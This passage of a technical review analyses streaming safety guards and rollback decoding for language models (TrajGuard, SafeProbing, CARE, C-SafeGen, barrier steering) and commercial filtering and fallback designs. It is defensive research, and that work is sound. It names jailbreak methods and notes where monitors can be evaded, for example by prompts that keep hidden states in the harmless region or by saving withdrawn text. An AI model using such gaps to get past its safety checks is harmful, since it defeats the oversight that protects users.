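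Running the second check in parallel keeps total time close to that of the small Qwen guard. But the base model continues writing during the check, and the reasoning can be up to 1,024 tokens long. If the small guard writes five times as fast as the base model, 200 tokens of reasoning take as long as 40 tokens of the answer. A provider would then need to hold back at least 40 tokens to keep a harmful passage off the screen.

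*SentGuard* (2026) takes a middle course by checking whole sentences. It holds each sentence in a small buffer, checks it while the base model writes the next one, and releases it only if it passes. The detector therefore rarely has to judge an incomplete thought. The user has to wait for each full sentence, and the wait could be long when the model writes long sentences.

### TrajGuard: following the base model's hidden states

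The detectors above use a separate model to check the answer. Two other systems from 2026 check the base model's internal representations, on the theory that these still differ between harmful and harmless text when the model has been jailbroken.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often look much like those for a harmless request, because the attacker has disguised the request. As the model generates the harmful details, its hidden states move towards those that openly malicious requests produce. This shift began after more than 37 tokens on average in Llama 2, but almost at once in Vicuna.

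The researchers first recorded hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, in the eight layers where jailbreaks stood out most. For each new token, TrajGuard then works as follows:

1. In each layer, it measures how far the hidden state lies from the average harmless one and from the average malicious one, taking into account how widely each group spreads. It subtracts the distance to the malicious group from the distance to the harmless group.
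2. It averages the result over the last eight tokens, ignoring extreme values, and over the eight layers.
3. It updates a running score, which is 0.8 times the previous score plus 0.2 times the new average.
4. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses and asks the base model whether the answer is safe.
5. If the model replies "unsafe", generation stops. Otherwise the running score returns to zero and the answer continues.

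The running score makes the alarm steadier but slower. Suppose the average in step 2 jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, and the threshold is 0.5. The score rises through 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74, so the pause comes at the sixth token. In the tests, TrajGuard stopped most kinds of attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but it needed about 86 tokens to stop DeepInception, which uses nested stories.

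Across 12 kinds of attack, TrajGuard reduced Vicuna's average attack success rate from 75% to 5%. Qwen3Guard reduced it to 8%, but Liu and colleagues used that guard only to screen prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence about streaming guards. TrajGuard's use of the base model as a judge is also odd, since the attack has just got past that model's safety training. When the researchers replaced this judge with a Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks, DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna fell from 16% to zero.

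TrajGuard raised Vicuna's refusals of harmless XSTest questions by 1.5 percentage points and caused no refusals of ordinary instructions. The abstract reports this increase as a false positive rate below 1.5%, but Vicuna was already refusing 37.0% of the XSTest questions. The second opinion in step 4 is the main reason the increase was so small. Without it, false alarms rose by 18.4 points across the harmless test questions.

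The reported delay is 5.2 milliseconds per token, which adds 26% to the generation time of a model that otherwise produces 50 tokens a second. In another test in the same paper, the delay was 189.9 milliseconds per answer. At 5.2 milliseconds per token, that would be an answer of about 37 tokens, well below the 128-token limit, so the two figures may come from different mixtures of questions. Because the limit was so short, the tests don't measure false alarms or late-developing harm in long answers.

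TrajGuard needs access to the base model's hidden states, which a provider has but a customer using a commercial interface usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could look for prompts that keep the hidden states in the harmless region. They also expect to need new reference data for specialised subjects such as medicine or law.

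### In-decoding safety probing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, started from the observation that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Their method, SafeProbing, tests how ready the model is to write one. At randomly chosen points in the answer, the software temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and computes

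L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(dᵢ | text so far, added words, earlier tokens of d)

where d is the phrase "illegal and unethical" and n is its length in tokens. A low L means that the model finds the phrase a natural continuation. If L falls below 2.0, which corresponds to an average probability of about 13.5% per token, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it discards the added words, and the answer continues as if nothing had happened.

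In one of the paper's examples, a guide to identity theft, L was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 after advice on collecting personal details and 0.07 after a passage about buying stolen data. It then rose to 5.29 after a closing sentence about protecting people from identity theft. A check of the finished answer would have missed the harm, because the last sentence made a disclaimer seem out of place. A correct answer to a school mathematics problem had an L of 9.50.

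The same pattern held in the main tests. Against the AutoDAN-Turbo attack on Qwen2.5-7B, 26.7% of answers were safe without a defence, 28.8% with a single check at the end, and 96.0% with checks at 20% of the tokens.

Zhao and colleagues lightly trained a copy of the base model on about 1,000 examples to separate harmful from harmless text more clearly. They use this copy for the probing and the original model to write the answer. Without the training, the method stopped somewhat fewer attacks and wrongly refused 23 harmless XSTest questions instead of 18.

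SafeProbing's result also depends on the exact wording of the phrase. Under the AutoDAN attack, half of the untrained model's lowest L values were above 2.15 when the phrase was "against the law", so the threshold of 2.0 would miss more than half of the attacks. With "illegal and unethical", 90% of the values were at or below 1.41. A phrase about illegality may also work poorly for some kinds of harm, such as encouragement of an eating disorder, and it could fit naturally after a harmless description of a crime in a novel.

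Checking 20% of the tokens made answers take 48% longer, and checking 5% made them take 12% longer. The lower rate worked almost as well, with 93.1% safe answers against AutoDAN-Turbo, probably because jailbroken answers tend to be harmful for a long stretch. With checks at 5% of the tokens, the chance of missing a 100-token harmful passage entirely is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, compared with 60% for a 10-token insult.

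Answer quality barely changed. The average Just-Eval rating fell from 4.64 to 4.63 out of 5 for Qwen2.5 and from 4.38 to 4.33 for Mistral, and both models' accuracy in school mathematics stayed the same. This is expected, because the method either leaves an answer unchanged or replaces it with a refusal.

The table brings together the figures for unwanted refusals and delay.

| Detector | Unwanted refusals | Delay |
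|---|---|---|
| Stream Qwen3Guard | 28.4% (smallest) or 11.4% (largest) of sensitive requests | Reads each token once; no figure for a user's wait |
| NExT-Guard | Not reported | Not reported |
| FreoStream | 7.2% of the same requests | Total time close to that of the smallest Stream Qwen3Guard |
| TrajGuard | 1.5 points more than Vicuna alone on XSTest | 5.2 milliseconds per token |
| SafeProbing | 18 XSTest questions with Qwen2.5, 11 with Mistral | 12% to 48% more time |

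SafeProbing's refusal rates on XSTest's 250 harmless questions are 7.2% and 4.4%. The detectors can't be ranked from the table, because the base models, the questions and the ways of counting refusals all differ.

### How false alarms add up

If each check of a harmless answer has a probability q of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

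1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a check after every 20 tokens, a 500-token answer goes through 25 checks. If the error rate per check, q, is 0.2%, the software would interrupt 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 4.9%, of harmless answers. A detector that checked all 500 tokens with the same error rate would interrupt 63% of them. To stay below 5%, it would need an error rate of about 0.01% per token.

In practice, the errors are correlated. Each check covers nearly the same text as the one before, and an answer about drug doses contains suspicious words throughout, while an answer about sorting a list may contain none. Suppose that 1% of harmless answers concern sensitive subjects and have a 20% chance of a false alarm at each check, and that the other 99% never set off the guard. The average error rate per check is still 0.2%, but the software now interrupts only about 1% of all harmless answers, including 99.6% of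 those on sensitive subjects.

The average rate per check therefore doesn't determine how many answers are interrupted. With 25 checks at 0.2% each, the share could range from 0.2%, if the same answers fail every check, to 5%, if no answer fails more than one. Even when the overall share is low, the service can be nearly useless to a nurse or a crime novelist. The Qwen team warns that its guards may also flag text from some demographic, linguistic or cultural groups more often, as the toxicity classifiers of 2019 to 2021 did.

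TrajGuard shows how strong this dependence can be. Its threshold is set so that only 0.5% of the scores in harmless answers exceed it. If successive scores were independent, three high scores in a row would occur in about one in 60,000 answers of 128 tokens, but the software paused for a second opinion about six times per 100 ordinary instructions. Each score includes four fifths of the previous one, so one high score is likely to follow another.

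Requiring several high scores in a row before acting still reduces refusals of harmless questions, but it lets more attacks through. On Vicuna, acting on a single high score raised these refusals by 8.9 percentage points, and 2% of attacks succeeded. With three in a row, the figures were 1.5 points and 5%, and with five they were 0.8 points and 10%.

Dependent errors also cause problems for rollback. If the guard wrongly flags an answer because of its subject, it may flag the rewritten version too, since that will usually have the same subject. CARE could then use up all five attempts on a harmless answer.

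### Rollback compared with safety training

A provider that can train its own model for safety might not need to run a detector alongside it. The Qwen team tested both approaches on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly or after a visible chain of reasoning, which the report calls thinking. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and some harmless ones that look similar.

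For rollback, they ran CARE with the 4-billion-parameter Stream Qwen3Guard, a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. For training, they used reinforcement learning, with Generative Qwen3Guard judging both the reasoning and the answer. They tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if everything was safe and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward was based on a helpfulness score H from another model:

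- H for a safe answer that is not a refusal
- the lower of H and −5 for a refusal
- the lower of H and −10 if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

A refusal with an H above −10 therefore always scores better than a harmful answer, and a safe and useful reply normally scores best.

The table's safety columns show the percentage of responses that each of two judges, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, rated safe. Neither judge is the guard used in training or rollback.

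| Mode and method | Safety, Qwen3-235B | Safety, WildGuard | Refusals | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no defence | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9% | – |
| Direct, CARE | 85.7 | 95.7 | Not reported | 70.1 |
| Direct, hybrid training | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3% | – |
| Direct, guard-only training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6% | – |
| Thinking, no defence | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5% | – |
| Thinking, CARE | 72.0 | 88.9 | Not reported | 101.0 |
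| Thinking, hybrid training | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2% | – |
| Thinking, guard-only training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2% | – |

Guard-only training mostly taught the model to refuse. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model that answers directly must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. Hybrid training avoided this and still made most answers safe, so it is the more useful comparison.

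When the model answered directly, CARE was almost as safe as hybrid training, with a gap of 0.8 points measured with Qwen3-235B and 2.4 with WildGuard. When the model reasoned first, the gap grew to 11.4 and 8.5 points. The detector's slowness on reasoning probably explains part of this. Harmful reasoning that leaves the buffer before the detector flags it stays in the context and can influence the answer. CARE also lets the text continue after five failed attempts, and it has more chances to fail in longer responses.

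The two judges differ by 10 to 17 points on the same CARE and hybrid-training responses, so the exact scores are much less certain than the ranking. Qwen3-235B is also not fully independent of the two guards, because an earlier version helped label the data for both, and it may make some of the same errors. WildGuard, which comes from another developer, also ranks hybrid training ahead of CARE in both modes.

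CARE makes the user wait, whereas the trained model runs at its usual speed. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, with a 40-token buffer, waits of 70.1 and 101.0 tokens correspond to 0.75 and about 1.5 rewrites per response. At 50 tokens a second, those waits would last 1.4 and 2.0 seconds. Most of the test prompts were attacks, so ordinary users should wait closer to the 0.8 seconds needed to fill the buffer. These figures exclude the computation done by the guard, which in this test was as large as the base model and had to process every token.

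Training can affect every answer, including those unrelated to safety. The next table shows scores on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Mode | GPQA, before and after hybrid training | AIME 2025, before and after hybrid training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.7 → 40.8 | 19.1 → 18.2 |
| Thinking | 55.9 → 51.2 | 65.6 → 63.5 |

The 4.7-point loss on GPQA is the most worrying of these changes. The others are small, and the 2.1-point difference on AIME amounts to less than one of its 30 problems. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model's win rate rose from 9.5% to 10.7% in direct mode and from 13.7% to 16.6% with thinking.

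The Qwen team did not report CARE's scores on GPQA or AIME, so the loss of ability is known only for safety training. CARE should rarely affect AIME, since a guard is unlikely to flag a geometry problem. It could affect GPQA more, because GPQA includes chemistry and biology, where a guard could mistake a legitimate answer for dangerous advice. In the *Any-Depth Alignment* comparison, a guard model flagged 13.2% of harmless exam questions. A similar error rate on GPQA could lower CARE's score more than safety training lowered the model's.

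The report gives a quality score for CARE, which rose from 50.0 to 66.4 in direct mode and from 58.1 to 67.8 with thinking. Qwen3-235B judged the responses, but the report doesn't specify the prompts. If they came from WildJailbreak, the judge may have preferred CARE's answers largely because they were safer. The scores also can't be compared with the Arena-Hard win rates, which came from a different judge, GPT-4.1.

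## Choosing where to rewind, and what can be guaranteed, 2026

Even with a perfect detector, a system must still choose how much text to delete. CARE always deletes its buffer, usually 40 tokens, and starts each new attempt from the text before it, which Hu and colleagues treat as confirmed safe. But text that is harmless in itself can make harmful text likely to follow. Suppose a jailbroken model opens with "Here is the full plan, from choosing a target to hiding the money", and reaches usable advice on fraud at token 120. Deleting tokens 81 to 120 leaves the opening in place, and the model will probably continue with the plan.

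If only 10% of the continuations from the point CARE rewinds to are safe, and the attempts are independent, all five of its attempts fail 59% of the time. If the software also deleted the opening and returned to a point where 90% of continuations are safe, a single attempt would fail 10% of the time. A longer buffer might also reach that earlier point, but it delays every answer, and different answers need different buffer lengths.

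### Rewinding to where the risk built up

*RBCBF* (ICML 2026) chooses the rollback point separately for each answer. It treats a violation as the result of risk that accumulates through the text, finds the places that contributed most, and rewinds to one of them. It then applies several rules at once to restrict the next-token probabilities, so the model is less likely to return to the same content.

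The table illustrates the idea with invented figures for the fraud example. It is not RBCBF's own calculation.

| Latest text | Chance that the answer ends safely | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 95% | – |
| Opening that announces a full plan | 40% | 55 points |
| Sentence on choosing a target | 30% | 10 points |
| Sentence on gaining trust | 25% | 5 points |
| First usable instruction | 0% | 25 points |

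A guard that detects visible harm triggers at the last row. If a fixed 40-token rollback covers the last two sentences, it returns to a point where the chance of a safe ending is only 30%. The opening should be replaced instead, because it introduced more than half of the risk.

In jailbreak tests, RBCBF produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods, and substantially fewer violations recurred after a correction. Either half of the method could explain the drop in recurrence, since restricting the next tokens also makes it harder to repeat the violation. According to the abstract, earlier methods lose quality, but the improvements claimed for RBCBF are in harm and recurrence.

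To choose a point this way, the software needs a signal that reacts before the harmful words appear. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) trains a value function for this. The prefix scorers of 2023 predicted how an answer would end, whereas this function estimates the worst moment still to come. Roughly, the value of each position is the lower of its own safety score and the value of the next position. If four successive positions score 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.7, their values are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.7, so the function signals the unsafe third position from the start. A scorer based only on the ending would return 0.7 and fail to detect it. In one example, the function signalled risk before an insult appeared. RE-Control, an earlier method tested as a monitor, rated nearly everything safe, so it recognised every safe completion but almost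 none of the unsafe ones.

### Limiting each step with a barrier

The second half of RBCBF borrows from control theory, where engineers use control barrier functions to keep a machine, such as a robot, inside a safe region. The function b is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. For a system that moves in steps, a common rule is

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × b(current state)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.25 and b = 0.8, the next state must have a value of at least 0.6, and the one after that at least 0.45. The system may approach the edge, but it can use up only a quarter of the remaining distance at each step, so it never crosses.

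*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) applies a filter of this kind to a language model's predicted tokens. The filter is an add-on that requires no fine-tuning and can use any existing model that evaluates text for the desired property.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, applied the barrier to hidden states instead. They train small classifiers to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe answers, and use each classifier's output as b. When a state h_t falls on the unsafe side, the software looks for the change u that stays closest to the model's own latest movement, h_t − h_{t−1}, while satisfying

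∇b(h_t) · u + α × b(h_t) ≥ 0

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. Suppose b(h_t) is −0.2, α is 1, and the model's own movement would lower b by 0.5. The new movement has to raise b by at least 0.2, so the correction must supply 0.7. A direct formula gives the answer, which made steering 58 to 79 times faster than with SaP, a similar method that has to search for each correction.

BarrierSteer substantially reduced attack success across four model families and ten kinds of attack, while largely preserving scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Increasing α pushes unsafe states back harder but can further reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

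The guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures what people mean by safety, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. The barrier may not fully do so, because they label every token in an unsafe answer "unsafe", including a harmless opening that could equally begin a safe answer. This may help the barrier react early, but it also makes the boundary partly arbitrary. The guarantee also applies to hidden states that change smoothly, not to the words users read.

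### C-SafeGen: checking one claim at a time

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, let the content of the answer determine where each rewind ends. Their decoding algorithm, CSD, checks the answer one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence:

1. The base model writes until a full stop, a line break or a similar token becomes sufficiently probable. If the passage has reached a minimum length, the software treats it as a complete claim.
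2. A guard reads the prompt and the answer so far. The software subtracts the probability of the most likely harmful category from the probability of "safe".
3. If the difference is at or below a threshold, the software deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. Otherwise, the claim stays.
4. If the answer makes too little progress, the software disturbs the base model's KV cache, for example by adding random noise, to obtain more varied claims.

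If the guard has only two categories, a threshold of 0.8 means a claim must be more than 90% likely to be safe. Kang and colleagues describe a threshold of 1 as strict enforcement, but under their formula even a claim that is certainly safe would fail.

The tests of CSD used harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with GCG suffixes optimised against each base model. CSD had a lower average risk than SafeDecoding, two prompt-based defences and best-of-10. The paper lists one of the base models as "Llama-3.1-13B", but Meta did not release Llama 3.1 in that size.

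| Method | Time per prompt |
|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | Over 40 seconds |
| CSD | About 7 seconds |
| CSD with the guard's cache | Under 5 seconds |

If best-of-10 generated its answers one after another, each took roughly 4 seconds, so cached CSD is not much slower than generating a single answer. A provider could instead generate the ten answers in parallel, which would use more hardware but remove much of the 40-second wait.

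Kang and colleagues say that CSD preserves high-quality output, but they measured only risk and run time, not answer quality or over-refusal. The omission matters most for the random noise in step 4, which could easily make text less coherent. Raising the threshold lowered the measured risk, but it should also make the software delete more harmless claims, which they did not count.

### Local resampling and conditioning on safety

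A small example disproves the paper's theorem that CSD without the noise step produces the same distribution of answers as conditioning the base model on safety. Conditioning means generating complete answers until the guard accepts one. If the theorem were true, a provider could get the same result much faster by rewriting one claim at a time.

Suppose a model's answer has two claims. The first is either A or B, with equal probability, and both are harmless. The second is safe 90% of the time after A but only 10% of the time after B.

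| | A, then safe | A, then harmful | B, then safe | B, then harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Conditioned on safety | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Resampling only the second claim | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Conditioning discards most of the answers that begin with B. CSD keeps the opening because the guard has accepted it, and rewrites the second claim until a safe one appears. The example satisfies the theorem's assumption that one harmful claim makes the whole answer harmful.

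The error is in the proof's treatment of retries. Let v be the probability of drawing a particular safe claim, and u the probability that the guard flags whatever the model writes. The safe claim can appear on the first attempt, or after one flagged attempt, or after two, so its total probability is

v + u × v + u² × v + … = v / (1 − u)

The proof multiplies each term by an extra (1 − u), which reduces the sum to v and removes the effect of the retries. It then divides the result for the whole answer by the overall share of safe answers, without deriving that step. With the correct sum, the probability of A followed by a safe claim is 0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.1), or 50%, and the result for B is the same. The theorem holds only in special cases, such as when every accepted opening leaves the same chance of later harm.

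The difference may affect quality. Under local resampling, half of all answers continue B in a way the model would produce only one time in ten. Such a continuation may be a strained change of subject, like the walkway answer from CARE. The KL divergence from the base model is 1.20 with local resampling and 0.69 with conditioning. The latter is the smallest possible for any method that always returns a safe answer.

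Local resampling can also be slower than starting again. In the example, starting again takes two complete answers on average, or four claims. Resampling takes an average of 6.6 claims, counting the opening and about 1.1 attempts after A or 10 after B. Resampling is faster when harm arises by chance instead of following from the opening. If an answer has ten claims and the guard flags each one 20% of the time, whatever came before, resampling takes 12.5 claims on average, while restarting at every flag takes about 42. In that case, both methods produce the same distribution of answers.

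The same problem occurs when software forces a model to follow a grammar, for example to produce valid JSON, a common data format. Blocking each token that would break the rules at that point doesn't give the base model's distribution conditioned on valid text. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding speculative decoding with rollback does not remove this distortion. The missing quantity is the chance that each opening leads to a valid ending. In the A and B example, multiplying the probability of each opening by its chance of a safe ending gives 45% and 5%, which rescale to 90% and 10%. This is the Bayes' rule calculation behind FUDGE and GeDi, and it requires an accurate prediction of that chance for every opening.

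A provider can also compromise between a short rewind and a complete restart. *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, as summarised by Papernotes, uses the acceptance procedure from speculative decoding to decide how much of the rejected text to keep. Going back a single token can greatly inflate the probability of rare text, and restarting takes too much computation, so the method accepts some distortion in exchange for speed.

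### What the risk certificate covers

The false theorem doesn't affect the other guarantee in C-SafeGen, an upper bound on average risk. To compute it, the provider runs the complete system on a set of N calibration prompts and has the guard score each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). If the average score is a, one version of the bound is the value b above a at which

a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b)) = log(1 / δ) / N

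where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Kang and colleagues also compute a bound from the binomial distribution and use the lower of the two.

With an average score of 5% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives a bound of about 7.7% for 500 calibration prompts and about 12% for 100. The provider can also test several settings if it divides δ among them, for example by testing each of ten settings at 0.5% for a total of 5%. Without this division, the setting that looks safest may only have scored well by chance on the calibration prompts. In tests with a maximum risk of 10%, the observed risk stayed below that level for every certified setting.

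The proof limits only the average risk across answers, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on the risk of each answer. An average of 5% could mean that one answer in 20 is completely unsafe.

The bound also covers only risk as the guard scores it. In the main set-up, as in CARE's tests, the same guard steers generation and scores the answers, so the certified risk leaves out any harm the guard misses. The mathematics would work equally well with scores between 0 and 1 from people or an independent judge. A provider could therefore certify something closer to real harm by having people label several hundred answers, although the bound would be only as reliable as their labels.

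The certificate also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. An attacker who studies the system and writes a new kind of prompt breaks that assumption. The GCG suffixes in the tests do not represent such an attacker, because Kang and colleagues optimised them against the base model without CSD. They acknowledge the dependence on the guard and the problem of new attacks. The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *C-SafeGen* described an extension that controls risk as queries arrive, but the 2026 text lists adaptive certification as future work.

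### Limiting unnecessary interventions

A system certified as low-risk can still change any number of good answers. Einbinder and colleagues derive a limit on how many good answers value-filtered decoding changes. This method removes every next token whose value (the probability that the base model would finish the answer safely from there) is below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities.

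If p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, the share of its safe answers that the filter would interrupt is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

For a set of prompts, the second factor becomes an average over the prompts that led to safe answers.

| Chance of a safe answer, p | Limit at c = 0.1 | Limit at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
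| 50% | 11.1% | 100% |

The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V) / V, where V is the value of the text so far. Among answers that end safely, these odds do not rise on average from one token to the next. Ville's inequality then limits the share of these answers whose odds ever cross the threshold, however long the answers are. By contrast, the limit for a detector with independent errors rises with the number of checks.

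In the A and B example, a threshold of 0.11 removes B. This interrupts the 10% of safe answers that begin with B, close to the formula's limit of 12.4%. All answers then begin with A, compared with 90% under conditioning. A threshold of 0.05 keeps both openings and removes only the harmful second claims, which gives the same 50–50 split as local resampling. So the threshold also determines how early the filter acts.

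If the values were exact, any threshold above zero that the prompt itself met would make every answer safe, because a finished harmful answer has a value of zero. In practice the values are hard to estimate, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using answers already known to be safe, so that the filter interrupts no more than a chosen share of them. This restores the limit on unnecessary interventions for similar prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimator will recognise harmful text.

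They also argue that a filter tolerates estimation errors better than the exponential weighting used in controlled decoding. An error changes the filter's decision only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas every error changes the probabilities under exponential weighting. With exponential weighting at an intervention strength of 10, errors of up to 0.1 in each value can move up to 46% of the probability to different tokens. The filter loses its advantage when many tokens have values close to the threshold. Across several datasets, value-filtered decoding gave better combinations of safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model than earlier methods. However, the formal limit applies only to how many answers change, and a changed answer could be slightly shorter or completely useless.

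### A divergence budget

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) aims to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. It guarantees closeness to a safer model instead of relying on a classifier. At each token, it chooses the distribution closest to that of a useful but riskier model while keeping the KL divergence from the safer model within a set limit. The divergences add up over the answer, so limiting them at each token also limits the total.

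The smaller that total budget is, the stronger the protection. If the safer model would reproduce a particular passage once in ten billion answers, a budget of 1 still allows the combined system to reproduce it in up to about 5% of answers, and a budget of 10 allows up to about 46%. Over 200 tokens, a budget of 1 averages 0.005 per token. This keeps the output close to the safer model's, so the provider loses much of the riskier model's usefulness wherever the two disagree.

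## Delay, withdrawn text and interrupted answers for users

Value-filtered decoding limits how many good answers a system changes, but users also notice how the system changes them. They may wait longer for the first word, see text disappear or get an answer that stops halfway. The designs that large commercial services document are mostly simpler than rollback, and each affects users differently.

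### Holding text back or showing it at once

Microsoft lets business customers choose when its filter runs. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide to the OpenAI models it hosts, the default mode collects text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in chunks, so the user never sees a flagged passage. In the asynchronous mode, text appears token by token while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the answer stops, but the user may already have seen the offending text. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters and recommends that the customer's app then hide what it has shown.

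To hide text that is flagged 1,000 characters late, a buffer would have to hold about 250 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. At 50 tokens a second, every user would wait about five seconds for it to fill. CARE's 40-token buffer holds only about 160 characters.

Withdrawing harmful text can still protect someone who comes across it by accident. Most people read about four words a second, so they would see only about 20 words in five seconds. Withdrawal does little to stop someone who asked for the text, because a simple script can save everything as it arrives.

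Microsoft at first offered the asynchronous mode only to customers it had approved for modified filters, but now any customer can choose it. Microsoft suggests it for internal tools and writing assistants, and recommends the default for chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers may not cover text that is flagged as copyrighted after the user has seen it.

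Amazon Web Services offers the same choice, as *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. Its asynchronous mode blocks later chunks once it finds a problem but can't mask sensitive information, presumably because masking has to happen before the text appears.

| Design | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold text back until checked | Text in bursts, after a delay | Harmless answers are delayed too |
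| Show text and withdraw it later | Full speed, but some text may vanish | The user may have read or saved it |
| Stop the answer | Text that breaks off | Nothing useful replaces it |
| Roll back and rewrite | A pause, then a change of direction | The new text may fit badly |
| Hand over to another model | An answer from a different model | The other model may be less capable |

Stopping an answer is the simplest design for the provider, but it leaves work for app developers. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers that a stopped answer comes without an explanation, so they have to write one. They also have to remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or the model will keep refusing. A false alarm can therefore disrupt the rest of a conversation.

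### Waiting for the first word and pausing later

Wait tokens measure both the initial buffering delay and later pauses for rewriting. The table converts several values into seconds. The first is the delay from a 40-token buffer alone, the second is CARE's average with introspection, the third is for the setting at which about 1% of answers were harmful, and the last is for an answer that uses all five rewrites.

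| Wait tokens | 25 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second | 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| 57 | 2.3 s | 1.1 s | 0.6 s |
| 120 | 4.8 s | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 240 | 9.6 s | 4.8 s | 2.4 s |

A delay before the first word probably feels quite different from a pause at the end of the text. At 50 tokens a second, text appears about ten times as fast as people read. After four seconds, 200 tokens are on the screen and the user has read perhaps 20 of them, which leaves more than half a minute of reading. The user could easily miss a 0.8-second pause at the end of the text. A delay before the first word is easier to notice because the user has nothing to read yet.

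Hu and colleagues count delays before the first word and pauses during the answer equally. Their finding that longer buffers use waiting time better than repeated rewrites may therefore overstate the benefit to users. A longer buffer delays the first word of every answer, whereas repeated rewrites cause pauses only in flagged ones. The longer buffer was much safer, so it may still be the better choice. When the delay occurs matters less if a program needs the complete answer before it can proceed, or if the model has already spent a minute reasoning.

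### Extra computation in production

Safety checks also use computing power, which the provider pays for. CARE's rewrites add about 4% to a 400-token answer on average, but second models and large guards can add far more.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them and stop any that become harmful. They generated the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

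People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the result is weaker evidence about the later version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor to the 2025 system. Its classifiers judge the answer together with the conversation, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in context. A check that needs little computation screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier, much as FreoStream runs a second check after an alarm. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. It needed a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier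 that reads every exchange in full. That classifier was not the 2025 system, so dividing the earlier 23.7% by 40 wouldn't give the new overhead.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that redirect some requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience" than a refusal.

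What the user sees depends on when the classifier acts, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains for developers who turn the feature on:

- Before any text appears, the weaker model writes the whole answer. The wait for the first word includes the blocked attempt.
- Partway through a streamed answer, the text already sent stays on the screen and the weaker model continues from it.
- Partway through an answer that isn't streamed, the software drops the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again.

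The second case is almost the opposite of rollback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) assure developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that nothing the user has received is discarded. This spares users the strange experience of seeing text vanish, but any harmful opening also stays on the screen and in the context of the weaker model that takes over. Qi and colleagues found that models tend to continue such openings. The design relies on the weaker model's own safeguards and its lesser ability to supply the dangerous details.

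According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Claude's apps notify the user of the switch and then keep the conversation on the weaker model, even for harmless questions, until the user changes it back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. If users turn automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no replacement answer.

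Switching models adds computation because the new model can't use the first model's KV cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Storing that work for reuse normally costs at least 125% of the ordinary price for input text. Bricken and colleagues say that Anthropic charges 10% of the ordinary price instead after a switch. But if the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for both models' work.

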